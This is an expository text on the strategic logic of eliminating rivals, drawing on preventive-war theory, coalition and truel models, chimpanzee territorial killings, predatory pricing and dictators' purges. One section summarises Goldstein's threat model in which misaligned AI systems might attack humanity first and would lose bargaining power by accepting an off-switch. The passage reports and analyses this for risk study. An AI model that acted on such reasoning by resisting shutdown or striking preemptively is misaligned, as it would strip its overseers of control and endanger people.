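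In the worked example, war was worth 140 because victory gave the leader the second prize for certain. Suppose instead that a beaten rival may recover and rise anyway, leaving the leader with 10 in the second period, while a beaten leader still loses everything. War is then worth more than the best possible peace only if a victory has at least a 58% chance of being final. If the rival is sure to recover, war is worth 68.

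This is a serious problem for limited strikes. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, but Iraq went on to pursue them in secret. A strike that delays the rival may still be worthwhile if the rival's government or aims could change in the meantime, but the attacker may have to strike again.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev suggest one way fighting could solve the problem without eliminating either side. They model war as a series of battles with chances to negotiate in between. Each side is tempted to break any peace with a surprise attack. The prospect of a long, destructive war would deter them, but both want to settle as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight on. Each battle destroys resources and leaves less to gain from further fighting. Eventually the threats that protect a settlement become credible and peace can hold.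 By then, each side may be worse off than if it had handed over the disputed prize at the start.

The model deals with the advantage of surprise. It fits less well when the rival's strength comes from a growing population or economy, because that growth may continue after an armistice. When a dominant agent faces such a rival, the preventive argument favours either lasting control over it or no war.

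### The American atomic monopoly

From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. American officials knew that the monopoly would end. The period is therefore a natural test of the claim that a dominant state will strike before it loses its advantage.

Some people did urge action. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in a 1946 memorandum that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country that was not its ally to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London in April 1948 that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze its cities if it refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to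 make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. Churchill and Russell proposed ultimatums, hoping the Soviet Union would give way without a war.

The United States tried to negotiate over the source of the shift in power. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under either order, one side would have had to trust the other to do its part later, and the talks failed.

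The United States was in a poor position to win a preventive war. It had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. Its armed forces had shrunk from around 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to force a surrender or prevent a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

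Officials did not expect a Soviet bomb soon, either. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. NSC-68, a major review of national strategy from April 1950, rejected preventive war on both military and moral grounds. When Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, publicly offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites later that year, the Air Force suspended him.

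The peace is compatible with Powell's condition. A war would have been very destructive and would probably not have eliminated the Soviet Union. American atomic strength was also growing through most of the monopoly, so waiting at first improved the United States' chances in a war. Even after 1949, the United States kept a large lead in bombs and the means to deliver them, so the shift in power was smaller and slower than the end of a monopoly might suggest.

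But nobody can measure what either government thought its chances were, and a theorist could have explained a war in 1948 as easily by assuming a larger shift in power or less damage from fighting. The case does refute the simpler idea that a dominant state will attack whenever it foresees losing the advantage of a decisive weapon. We can't tell from it whether strategy or conscience did more to prevent the war, because both were reasons not to attack.

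### When the weaker side fears elimination

A dominant agent can also be the rising side. Its rivals then have the preventive motive and may attack while they can still do harm. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

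In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reduce this risk. Some people think powerful AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance in every kind of power that it could keep indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure this is possible, but a rival's belief that it is would be enough to create the risk. A government that expects the United States to destroy its state might risk even nuclear war to prevent that.

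They propose that the United States commit itself not to threaten the survival of other states, even if it gains the power to do so. They argue that this restraint is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would severely harm the United States even if it won.

A commitment to restraint can prevent a first strike even if the rival still has doubts. Suppose a rival gets 50 if the dominant agent leaves it alone, nothing if it is eliminated, and 20 if it strikes first. The rival will strike only if it thinks elimination is more than 60% likely, so a commitment that lowers its estimate from 70% to 50% is enough. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will obtain it and whether it would use it against them. Rivals may also expect to catch up later, in which case the commitment only has to last until they do.

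Making a large sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill is a poor way to make this commitment. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one, because it plans to exploit its advantage afterwards. It would therefore make the same sacrifice and wait. A public promise is somewhat better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary, and a state that no longer depended on others could ignore their disapproval. And even a sincere government cannot be sure what its successors will want, or what it will want itself once it has so much power.

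A deposit could make the promise more credible. The United States might place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter even after AI had made the United States enormously richer. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

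Patell and Guest also consider removing the option of attack, for example by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would need to verify that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. A system that could not design weapons itself might still do research that led to them, or help build a successor without the limits.

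Measures that need no new technology are weaker, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave, and Congress could take more control over first strikes. The wording of such laws would matter. For example, a fast attack by machines might not count as a significant armed conflict under a 2014 bill on war powers, which defined one as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

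Patell and Guest think a credible commitment would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power. An agent that hopes to eliminate its rivals easily in the future therefore first faces a dangerous period in which they can see what is coming and can still strike. The agent would benefit greatly from being able to bind itself during that period, even if it later regretted doing so.

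### AI as the rising side

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, reverses the roles and treats humanity as the declining power. The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and together have roughly human-level power. They could fight without a government of their own, but they would have to coordinate to some extent.

Goldstein expects large shifts in power between humans and such systems. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly. They can also help build better AI, which could speed up their progress. Under Powell's condition, sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because they leave the two sides no time to adjust their bargain in small steps. Humans might attack before the AI systems grew stronger, and the AI systems might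 anticipate this and attack first.

Some of the obvious compromises would themselves shift power, as control of the Golan Heights did. The AI systems would become weaker in every later dispute if they accepted an off-switch, and stronger if humans allowed them a limited right to improve themselves.

Other things that help keep wars rare or limited might also be missing. Goldstein points out that neither side would have past wars to judge its chances by. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems might have nothing equivalent to lose.

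To reduce the danger, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, in particular by preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. This would directly limit the size of the shift in power. Humanity has this option because it builds its potential rival. Few declining powers have had it; Sparta, for example, could not control how fast Athens grew. Humans would still have to agree on the limit and enforce it among themselves.

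Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade would give both sides more to lose from war. The effect on Powell's condition is less clear, because trade raises the value of peace but could also help the AI systems accumulate resources and so speed up the shift in power.

Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's. A vastly stronger system would have as little need to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants, since it would lose almost nothing by fighting them. It would also have no reason to fear having to accept a bad peace later, unless humans could build something to rival it. People usually destroy an anthill because they want the ground, not because they fear what the ants might do later.

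## When there is more than one rival

The models in the last two sections have only two sides, so whatever the loser gives up goes to the winner, and nobody else can interfere. When there are more than two, the surviving rivals may take part of what an eliminated rival leaves behind, and its removal changes which of the remaining players could defeat the others by combining.

### Who gains when a rival disappears

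The biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that killing one rival can help another. Suppose an animal has two rivals, B and C, and can kill B. Because B and C also compete with each other, killing B helps C without any effort on C's part. If B had lived, it might have spent some of its strength fighting C. Dawkins compares this with pest control, where farmers sometimes wipe out one pest and end up worse off than before because another pest benefits more than they do.

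To explain why animals so often hold back from killing their rivals, Dawkins built on *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) by John Maynard Smith and George Price. The paper showed that restraint can benefit the individual, though many biologists had assumed it was for the good of the species. Where all-out fighters are common, they mostly meet each other and often get badly hurt. In Dawkins's illustration, a win is worth 50 points and a serious injury loses 100. When two all-out fighters meet, each loses 25 on average, so an animal that runs away does better. The argument about B and C is a further reason for restraint, since even an animal that wins easily may gain little.

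Suppose a rival takes 20 of the prize in every period, and the dominant agent would have to give up 100 once to eliminate it. At δ = 0.9, the 20 a period is worth 200 today. If there is no other rival, the agent gets all 200 and comes out 100 ahead. If one other rival takes half of the 20, the agent only breaks even. If four other rivals share the 20 equally with the agent, the agent gets 4 a period, worth 40, and loses 60 overall, while each of the others gains 40 without giving up anything. All five would then benefit if the rival were eliminated, but none of them has reason to eliminate it.

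Sharing the benefit means the agent must be more patient for elimination to be worthwhile, but it does not rule elimination out. With four other rivals, the agent breaks even at δ = 0.96.

The argument is also weaker for an agent that is much larger than the others. Suppose the survivors divide the 20 in proportion to what they hold, and the dominant agent holds 60 of the remaining 80. It then gets 15 a period, worth 150 at δ = 0.9, so elimination is worthwhile after all. Similarly, a firm that would gain most of a bankrupt competitor's customers has more reason to bankrupt it than a small firm does.

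### Chimpanzees that took the land themselves

Dawkins allowed for cases in which the killer can take over what the victim had. A male elephant seal might benefit from killing a rival whose harem he could acquire, although the rival will fight back. The same can be true of land, because a neighbour is well placed to occupy it.

The Ngogo chimpanzees of Kibale National Park in Uganda did this. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of this community killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of the victims lived to the north-east. In 2009, the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

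| | Three years before the expansion | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |

After allowing for the number and ages of the females, Wood and colleagues estimate that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year under the later conditions as under the earlier ones. For a female who lived to 50, the expected number of offspring surviving to age three rose from 2.2 to 7.4.

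More land probably meant more food for each mother. The killings may also have protected the group's infants directly, since chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants. Wood and colleagues checked whether the forest had simply become more productive, but the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before.

The attackers also risked little for these gains. John Mitani, one of the researchers, explains in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that 10 to 20 chimpanzees often take part in a killing, after first isolating a single victim. So the two main obstacles in Dawkins's argument, a dangerous fight and a benefit that goes to others, were both small. The second did not disappear, because a male who stayed at home could still feed on the new land. But the community's males fathered all its infants, so the attackers as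 a group received much of the benefit.

This evidence comes from one expansion by one community, compared only with its own past. The samples are small, so although the estimated risk of death for infants was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 21.5. Ngogo was also unusually large, with 154 members in early 2010, so it could outnumber its neighbours more easily than most communities could. The comparison does not show whether other neighbouring groups also gained from the killings. Gabon may provide a second case. *Home range size in central chimpanzees* reports evidence suggesting that the Rekambo community expanded southwards after killing several members of the group living there.

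Removing one group can also bring the winner into contact with the next. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, one chimpanzee community destroyed a group that had split from it and took back most of the land. The winner then came into conflict with two other communities.

The next enemy at Ngogo came from within the community, which began to divide in 2015 and by 2018 had become two separate groups, a Western one with 83 chimpanzees and a Central one with 107. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2024 the Western group attacked seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group. The smaller group was the aggressor, which suggests that the number of chimpanzees present at each attack mattered more than the total size of each group.

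Mitani suggests in Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) that the group's success may have harmed it by making it too large. If so, the baby boom helped cause the later conflict. But the male hierarchy had also changed, and several males who may have held the community together had died in 2014, so nobody can say how much the expansion contributed. The males of the two groups had grown up together and had been allies against their neighbours.

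### Which alliances can last

Members of any winning alliance may later turn on each other, and players who foresee this will be careful about which alliances they join. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this idea in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published the final version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

Each player has a known amount of power. In the simplest version, a coalition wins if it has more than half of the remaining players' total power. It can then eliminate everyone else and divide the prize among its members in proportion to their power. Players cannot make binding promises to spare each other later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it can profitably break away and take over. A breakaway group must have more than half of the coalition's power and must also be self-enforcing, since otherwise some of its members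 would be helping to cause their own elimination.

If two players have unequal power, the stronger has more than half of the total and eliminates the weaker. A pair is therefore self-enforcing only if the two have exactly equal power.

Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two have more than half the total of 12 and could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker member of any pair therefore has no reason to join, so all three survive. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that a coalition holds together because the smaller groups that could take it over would not hold together. They conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

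When a trio loses one member, the remaining two can end up fighting each other. In Rome's second triumvirate, Octavian pushed Lepidus aside in 36 BC and defeated Mark Antony five years later.

Suppose a fourth player with a power of 10 joins the 3, the 4 and the 5. It is dominant in the sense used here, since it could beat any one of the others, or any two. But the other three have 12 between them, which is more than half of the new total of 22. They can eliminate the strongest player, and they have no reason to fear what follows, because the three of them are already a self-enforcing coalition. Every coalition that includes the strongest player fails:

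| Coalition | Total power | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 alone | 10 | The other three have 12 |
| The 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | The 10 has more than half and eliminates its partner |
| The 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | The 10 still has more than half and eliminates both |
| All four | 22 | The other three have more than half and eliminate the 10 |

The strongest player would be willing to promise to spare an ally, but nobody can believe the promise, for the same reason that nobody could believe a rising rival's promise in Fearon's model of preventive war.

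More power can therefore make a player less safe. If several self-enforcing coalitions could win, the one with the least total power forms, because each of its members gets a larger share of the prize. Suppose the newcomer who joins the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 has a power of 2. The players with 3 and 4 would rather rule with the newcomer than with the player with 5, and those three can remain together, so they eliminate the player with 5. If the newcomer has a power of 6 or 10, the others eliminate it. With a power of 13, it can beat all three together and eliminates them. A player in the dangerous middle range has reason to avoid a general conflict, or to hide its strength, until it can beat all the others combined.

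The 10 might instead try to eliminate its rivals one at a time. If it could eliminate the 3 while the others stood by, it would face only 9 and could then defeat the other two. The 4 and the 5 therefore need to defend the 3 for their own safety. They may be tempted to leave the fighting to someone else, since Dawkins's argument about shared benefits also applies to weak players who want to be rid of a strong one. But the greater the threat, the clearer it should be to the players that they need one another. Against a 10, no two of them are enough, so each knows that the defence will fail without it. Against a 6, any two are enough, so each can hope that the other two will act.

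The model assumes that fighting costs nothing, that the stronger side always wins, and that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. The last assumption matters a lot when the deciding margin is 12 against 10. A dominant agent can exploit doubts about relative strength, or make it harder for the others to combine. Dictators often appoint loyal people to posts that need competent ones, and *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains this as a way of improving the regime's chances of survival. Such a ruler gives up some useful strength to have partners who are less likely to join a coalition against the ruler.

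### Why patience can hold a coalition together

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), by the same three economists, models purges within a junta. A junta is a small group, usually of military officers, that rules together. In the model, members who help to purge a colleague immediately receive a larger share of the spoils, but they may be purged next. Patient members give that danger more weight and keep the larger coalition together. If members are short-sighted, they take the larger share now, and one purge can follow another until a single person rules.

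Suppose, for example, that the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 divide a prize of 12 in each period in proportion to their power, so the weakest gets 3. If the weakest player helps the middle one purge the strongest, it gets 3/7 of the prize, or about 5.1, for one period. The middle player then purges it, and it gets nothing more. Staying in the full coalition is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9, so a patient player refuses to help. The weakest player helps only if δ is below about 0.42.

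In McBride and Skaperdas's two-player model, patience encouraged conflict. Here it discourages conflict because the player who would gain most from the purge cannot carry it out alone. At δ = 0.9, the 4 would get about 115 by purging the 5 and then the 3, compared with 40 from leaving the coalition as it is. Greater patience makes the 4 even more eager to purge, as it would in a two-player contest. But the 4 needs the 3's help to purge the 5, and the 3 would be purged next. The more the 3 values future payoffs, the less willing it is to help.

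This protection disappears once a player no longer needs help. If the player with 5 grew to 8, it could defeat the other two together, and they could not restrain it by being patient.

The junta result also depends on the stronger side being certain to win. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. The 3 and the 4 together then beat the 5 seven times out of twelve, and the 3 goes on to beat the 4 three times out of seven. The 3 therefore has a one in four chance of winning the whole prize of 12. That averages 3 a period, the same as it gets by staying, so the purge is a fair gamble for a player indifferent to risk. Whether to take it then depends on the cost of arms and the damage from fighting, as it did with two players, so patience could again favour conflict. The result is therefore most convincing where the weaker partner can be fairly sure of losing the next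 round.

### Aiming at the strongest

In the coalition model, the three weaker players act together. A strong player can also be in danger when its rivals make no agreement and each chooses whom to attack. Game theorists call the simplest case a truel, a duel with three people.

In a version from Wolfram Research's *Are You a Math Genius?*, A, B and C take turns shooting, in that order, until only one is left. The odds given for each pair imply that A hits one time in three, B two times in three and C five times in six. A's best plan is to fire into the air. B will then shoot at C, and C, if still alive, will shoot at B, because each would rather face A afterwards. Once one of them is dead, A gets the first shot at the survivor.

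If A follows this plan, A wins 41% of the time, B 40% and C, the best shot, 18%. If A instead fired the first shot at C, A's chance would fall to 32%, because a hit would leave A facing B with B to shoot next. As in Dawkins's argument, A gains nothing by removing either rival as long as B and C are fighting each other.

The order of play matters as much as skill. If C shot before B, the chances would be 55% for C, 38% for A and 7% for B. A strong player is much safer if it can strike before its most dangerous rival does.

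The weakest player can also do best when nobody moves first. In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) studied three-way duels in which all players fire at once and choose only their targets. In many cases there is a single equilibrium, in which the worst shot has the best chance of survival. Suppose the three players above each fire at the better shot of their two opponents. A and B aim at C, C aims at B, and nobody aims at A. A is therefore certain to survive the first round, while C has a 22% chance and B a 17% chance.

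Archetti (2011) applied this "survival of the weakest" to evolution. If contests involve only two animals, a stronger type should eventually replace a weaker one, yet populations remain varied, which has long puzzled biologists. Contests among three or more animals could help the weaker type persist.

Players in a truel care only about surviving, and one hit removes a player. Competition between firms or states is usually more gradual, and each period brings its own profits or losses. Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2009) modelled this kind of contest in *Selective Competition*, with three players who each divide their power between their two opponents. Whoever commits more to a fight gains power from the other side. Each player also receives an immediate payoff, which is smaller when the opponent commits more.

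Short-sighted players put slightly more effort into fighting the weaker of their two opponents, because this brings a larger immediate gain. Suppose three players have 38%, 32% and 30% of the total power. The two weaker players together use only about 30% of the total against the strongest, which uses its whole 38% against them. The strongest player therefore gains power and eventually drives them both out.

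If the players care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which the two weaker players concentrate on the strongest. In the same example, they commit more than 38% of the total against it. The strongest player loses ground, the three gradually become equal, and all of them stay in the game.

The weaker players need no agreement to target the strongest, and no threat to punish a partner who defects. Each bases its choice only on how strong everyone currently is. If they fought each other for a quick profit, the strongest player would grow until it could drive them out, and this risk is enough to keep them fighting it instead. Patience helps them for much the same reason as in a junta, since they have a future to lose if one player becomes too strong.

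Dubovik and Parakhonyak prove that this equilibrium exists, but not that patient players will always reach it. They also assume that no player starts with more than two fifths of the total power and that a player who exceeds that share wins, though they expect similar results if players drop out only when their power reaches zero. Their result therefore doesn't cover an agent that already holds more than that share when its rivals begin to worry about it.

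## Whether the gains last: new rivals and reputation

Eliminating a rival is worthwhile only if no new rival replaces it too soon. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the winner of a conflict keeps the whole prize forever, and in Wiseman's, firms fight to the last survivor only if no newcomers can enter. But a profitable market attracts new firms, and a ruler who removes a general has to appoint another.

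Economists have studied this problem mainly through predatory pricing. A dominant firm sets very low prices, loses money until a competitor leaves the market, and then has to raise prices to recoup the loss. If a new competitor arrives too soon, the firm doesn't recover the money it lost.

### The case against predatory pricing

The economist John McGee examined the trial record of the antitrust case that broke up Standard Oil in 1911. In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), he concluded that Standard had mostly bought its competitors and had not systematically used price wars to build its monopoly, though it was notorious for ruining smaller refiners that way.

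McGee thought buying out a rival made better business sense than a price war because it avoided the losses. If a firm sells nine times as much as its competitor and both sell at a dollar a unit below cost, the larger firm loses nine times as much. The competitor can also close its plant until prices recover. If it goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy the plant cheaply and reopen it, as happened with the American railways of the 1880s.

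McGee's argument became standard in the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who doubted that most supposed abuses of monopoly made commercial sense. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, quote Robert Bork, one of the school's leading lawyers, who called predation "a phenomenon that probably does not exist". The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1986. In 1993 it went further, requiring anyone who sues over predatory prices to show that the accused firm had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. Successful cases have since become much rarer, but that may only mean that recoupment is hard to prove.

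### How soon a newcomer arrives

Suppose a firm earns 60 a year with one competitor and would earn 80 a year alone. A year of very low prices would cut its profit to 10 and drive the competitor out. The firm gives up 50 to gain 20 a year, starting next year. If nobody ever replaces the competitor, the gain is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) at a yearly discount factor of δ, or 180 when δ = 0.9.

Now suppose that in each later year a new competitor enters with probability β, after which the firm earns 60 again. The gain is then worth

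20 × δ(1 − β) / [1 − δ(1 − β)].

This is the earlier formula with δ(1 − β) in place of δ, so the threat of entry has the same effect as impatience.

| Yearly chance of entry (β) | Gain at δ = 0.9 | Gain at δ = 0.96 | Gain as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 480 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 85 | 127 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 20 |

The price war costs 50. If β is 0.1, it is worthwhile at every δ in the table. If β is 0.25, the firm loses money at δ = 0.9 and barely gains at δ = 0.96. If β is above about 0.29, the price war is not worthwhile however patient the firm is. The argument that patience favours elimination therefore depends on newcomers being rare, because even a patient agent gains from elimination only until a new rival arrives.

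### The chain store paradox

A dominant firm might deter newcomers by fighting the first few so fiercely that the rest are afraid to enter the market. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this idea is surprisingly hard to justify.

In Selten's example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If it stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the business earns 1 from other activities. If it enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

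Deterrence looks very profitable. The chain earns 85 if fighting the first three entrants scares off the other 17 businesses, compared with only 40 if it shares the market in every town.

In the last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so the entrant knows that the chain would rather share the market and get 2 than fight and get nothing. A fight in the 19th town cannot change what will happen in the 20th, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 businesses enter and the chain never fights.

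Selten found the logic correct but said that if he owned the chain, he would still fight the early entrants. This conflict between the logic and common sense is the chain store paradox.

The argument uses backward induction, which has to start from a last town that everybody can foresee. Rey and colleagues note that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed the version in which the towns never run out in 1982 and found infinitely many equilibria, including some in which the fear of a price war keeps businesses out.

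### How a little doubt restores the threat

Milgrom and Roberts, and separately David Kreps and Robert Wilson, also explained why a chain might fight when the number of towns is limited. Suppose the businesses think there is a small chance that the chain is "tough" and would rather fight than share, perhaps because its owner enjoys a fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because businesses may mistake it for a tough one.

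With Selten's payoffs, a business gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain doesn't fight, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. It therefore stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 50% likely. In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the last business stays out only if it thinks the chain is more than 50% likely to be tough.

In the second-last town, an ordinary chain may fight to impress the last business. But if ordinary chains always fought there, the last business would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight raises the last business's estimate of the chance that the chain is tough to 50%. The chance of a fight is then twice the chance that the chain is tough, so the second-last business stays out if it thinks the chance of toughness is above 25%.

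The required chance halves with each additional town remaining, from 12.5% with three towns left to less than 1% with seven. If every business initially sees a 1% chance that the chain is tough, the first 14 stay out, and the chain earns 70 in those towns without a fight. Businesses have reason to test the chain only in the last six towns.

A chain loses this reputation if it shares the market even once, because sharing shows that it is not unusually aggressive, and all later businesses can then safely enter. The result also depends on people already suspecting that the chain might be unusually aggressive, which Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts had to assume.

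### Markets in which predation can pay

Rey and colleagues show that expectations alone can make predation worthwhile, even if everyone knows what kind of firm they face. In their model, a dominant firm stays in one market indefinitely while new competitors keep appearing.

Suppose β is 0.5 in the earlier example, so a temporary monopoly would be worth only 16 at δ = 0.9. If every newcomer expects a price war and could not recover the cost of entering before the war began, they all stay away. Driving out one competitor then brings a permanent monopoly worth 180, so the firm would fight, and newcomers are right to expect a war. But if newcomers expect the firm to tolerate them, they keep coming. Driving out a competitor is then worth only 16, less than the 50 it costs, so the firm tolerates them. Both outcomes are equilibria in the same market with the same costs. The dominant firm does better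 in the first, but it cannot choose what newcomers expect.

Newcomers can enter despite the threat of a price war if they earn enough before it begins. When Vanguard Airlines began flying between Dallas and Kansas City in January 1995, American Airlines took about five months to respond. The chip maker Qualcomm took about nine months to respond to a smaller competitor, Icera. A newcomer that can cover its costs in that time can enter, take the profit and leave when prices fall. The dominant firm then has to fight one newcomer after another, and it gains only if they appear rarely enough.

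A patient competitor is also harder to drive out. Suppose it would lose 30 in a one-year price war and earn 10 in each year afterwards. At δ = 0.9 those later profits are worth 90, so it leaves only if it expects the dominant firm to keep fighting rather than stop after one attempt.

Firms do attack newcomers, contrary to the claim that nobody tries predation. American Airlines cut its fares on Vanguard's route by more than a quarter and added flights, and Vanguard left. The US government sued American and lost, because the fares were still above cost. When the country's leading coffee roaster began refining sugar around 1900, the American Sugar Refining Company went into coffee roasting and started a price war there. These cases do not show whether the attackers recouped their losses.

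The winner's advantage is likely to last longer if newcomers have to start far behind. In many industries, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2012) modelled two such firms in *The economics of predation*. A low price wins a firm sales, which lower its later costs and keep its competitor's costs from falling. If the competitor leaves the market, a new firm may enter, but it starts with no experience.

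Besanko and colleagues solved the model by computer for a wide range of costs and demand. They often found equilibria in which very low prices led to less competition later, even without extreme assumptions. The same conditions typically also allowed an equilibrium with much milder pricing. The simulations counter the claim that predation makes no economic sense, but they don't measure how common it is in practice. They also make the motive for low prices harder to identify, since a firm that prices low to improve its own efficiency may drive out a competitor as a side effect.

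### Buying a competitor to shut it down

McGee's alternative to a price war was to buy the competitor. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied an extreme form of this in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), in which a drug company buys a firm developing a competing drug, then stops that drug's development.

Suppose a company earns 100 from its existing drug. A small firm could spend 30 to develop a new drug that would earn 60 and cut the old drug's earnings to 50. The small firm expects a profit of 30, while the company expects to lose 50, so both gain if the company buys the project for 40. The company would then have to spend 30 on development to raise its total earnings from 100 to 110, so it does better to shut the project down.

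Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that companies were less likely to continue developing the drug projects they acquired if those projects overlapped with their own products. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition and when its own patent was far from expiring. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a competing product. Such deals were also unusually common just below the size at which companies had to report them to the American competition authorities.

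The pattern fits the earlier arguments. If many firms compete with the buyer, they share the benefit when the new drug disappears, as Dawkins's surviving rivals do. If the buyer's patent is about to expire, cheap copies will soon take away its profits anyway. Patents on the new drug also make it hard for the sellers to start again with the same product. In a business without such protection, a firm that pays well for its competitors may encourage people to start new ones in the hope of selling them.

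### When a fierce reputation backfires

In the chain store game, a business that stays out is safe and earns 1. If it thinks entering would bring a 60% chance of a fight, entering is worth 0.8, so it stays out. But if it thinks the chain has more than a 20% chance of ruining it even if it stays out, entering is better. A reputation for fighting therefore deters rivals only if they also believe the dominant agent will leave them alone when they hold back.

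Frightened rivals can also act together. Selten's businesses decide one at a time, so the chain can fight the first to deter the rest. If all 20 opened on the same day, there would be no later entrants to deter, and an ordinary chain would share every market. Rivals that cannot act together may arm instead, so maintaining an armed peace takes more resources.

Governments face a similar problem when they use force against opponents. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers can deter unrest by showing that a regime can remove powerful people. But *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which repression makes protests rarer yet more dangerous to the government, because people who protest despite the risk show others how strongly they oppose the regime.

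*Tenure through Tyranny?* compares governments' responses to dissent in 69 African and Latin American states from 1990 to 2006. Leaders were more vulnerable to coups when they used less repression than a challenge would normally provoke, and more vulnerable to revolution when they used far more. Insiders may take a mild response as a sign of weakness, while an extreme one may convince the public that it has little to lose by rebelling. But leaders do not choose their level of repression at random, and a government may use extreme force because it is already collapsing.

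### When dictators purge

In a purge, a ruler dismisses, imprisons or kills powerful members of the regime. Rulers who fear a coup have a reason to purge the people who could carry one out, but those people can strike first. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army overthrew Sharif within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a ruler's officers would have a 20% chance of success if they attempted a coup now but expect a 50% chance next year. The ruler can weaken them until next year's chance is also 20%, and they will still gain nothing by acting now. If their chance is instead 50% now and they expect it to fall to 20% next year, they already have a reason to act, like a declining state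 considering a preventive war, and a purge would give them more.

Sudduth tested this idea on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges took place in about a tenth of these leaders' years in power. Leaders who had seized power in a coup were especially likely to purge in their first years, when their risk of facing another successful coup was unusually low. Their success had just shown that enough armed people supported them. Leaders who had come to power in other ways faced their greatest risk of a coup at the beginning and purged least then.

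Gaafar Nimeiry, for example, took power in Sudan in 1969 and soon dismissed three officers who had helped him do so. One of them attempted a coup, but forces loyal to Nimeiry defeated it.

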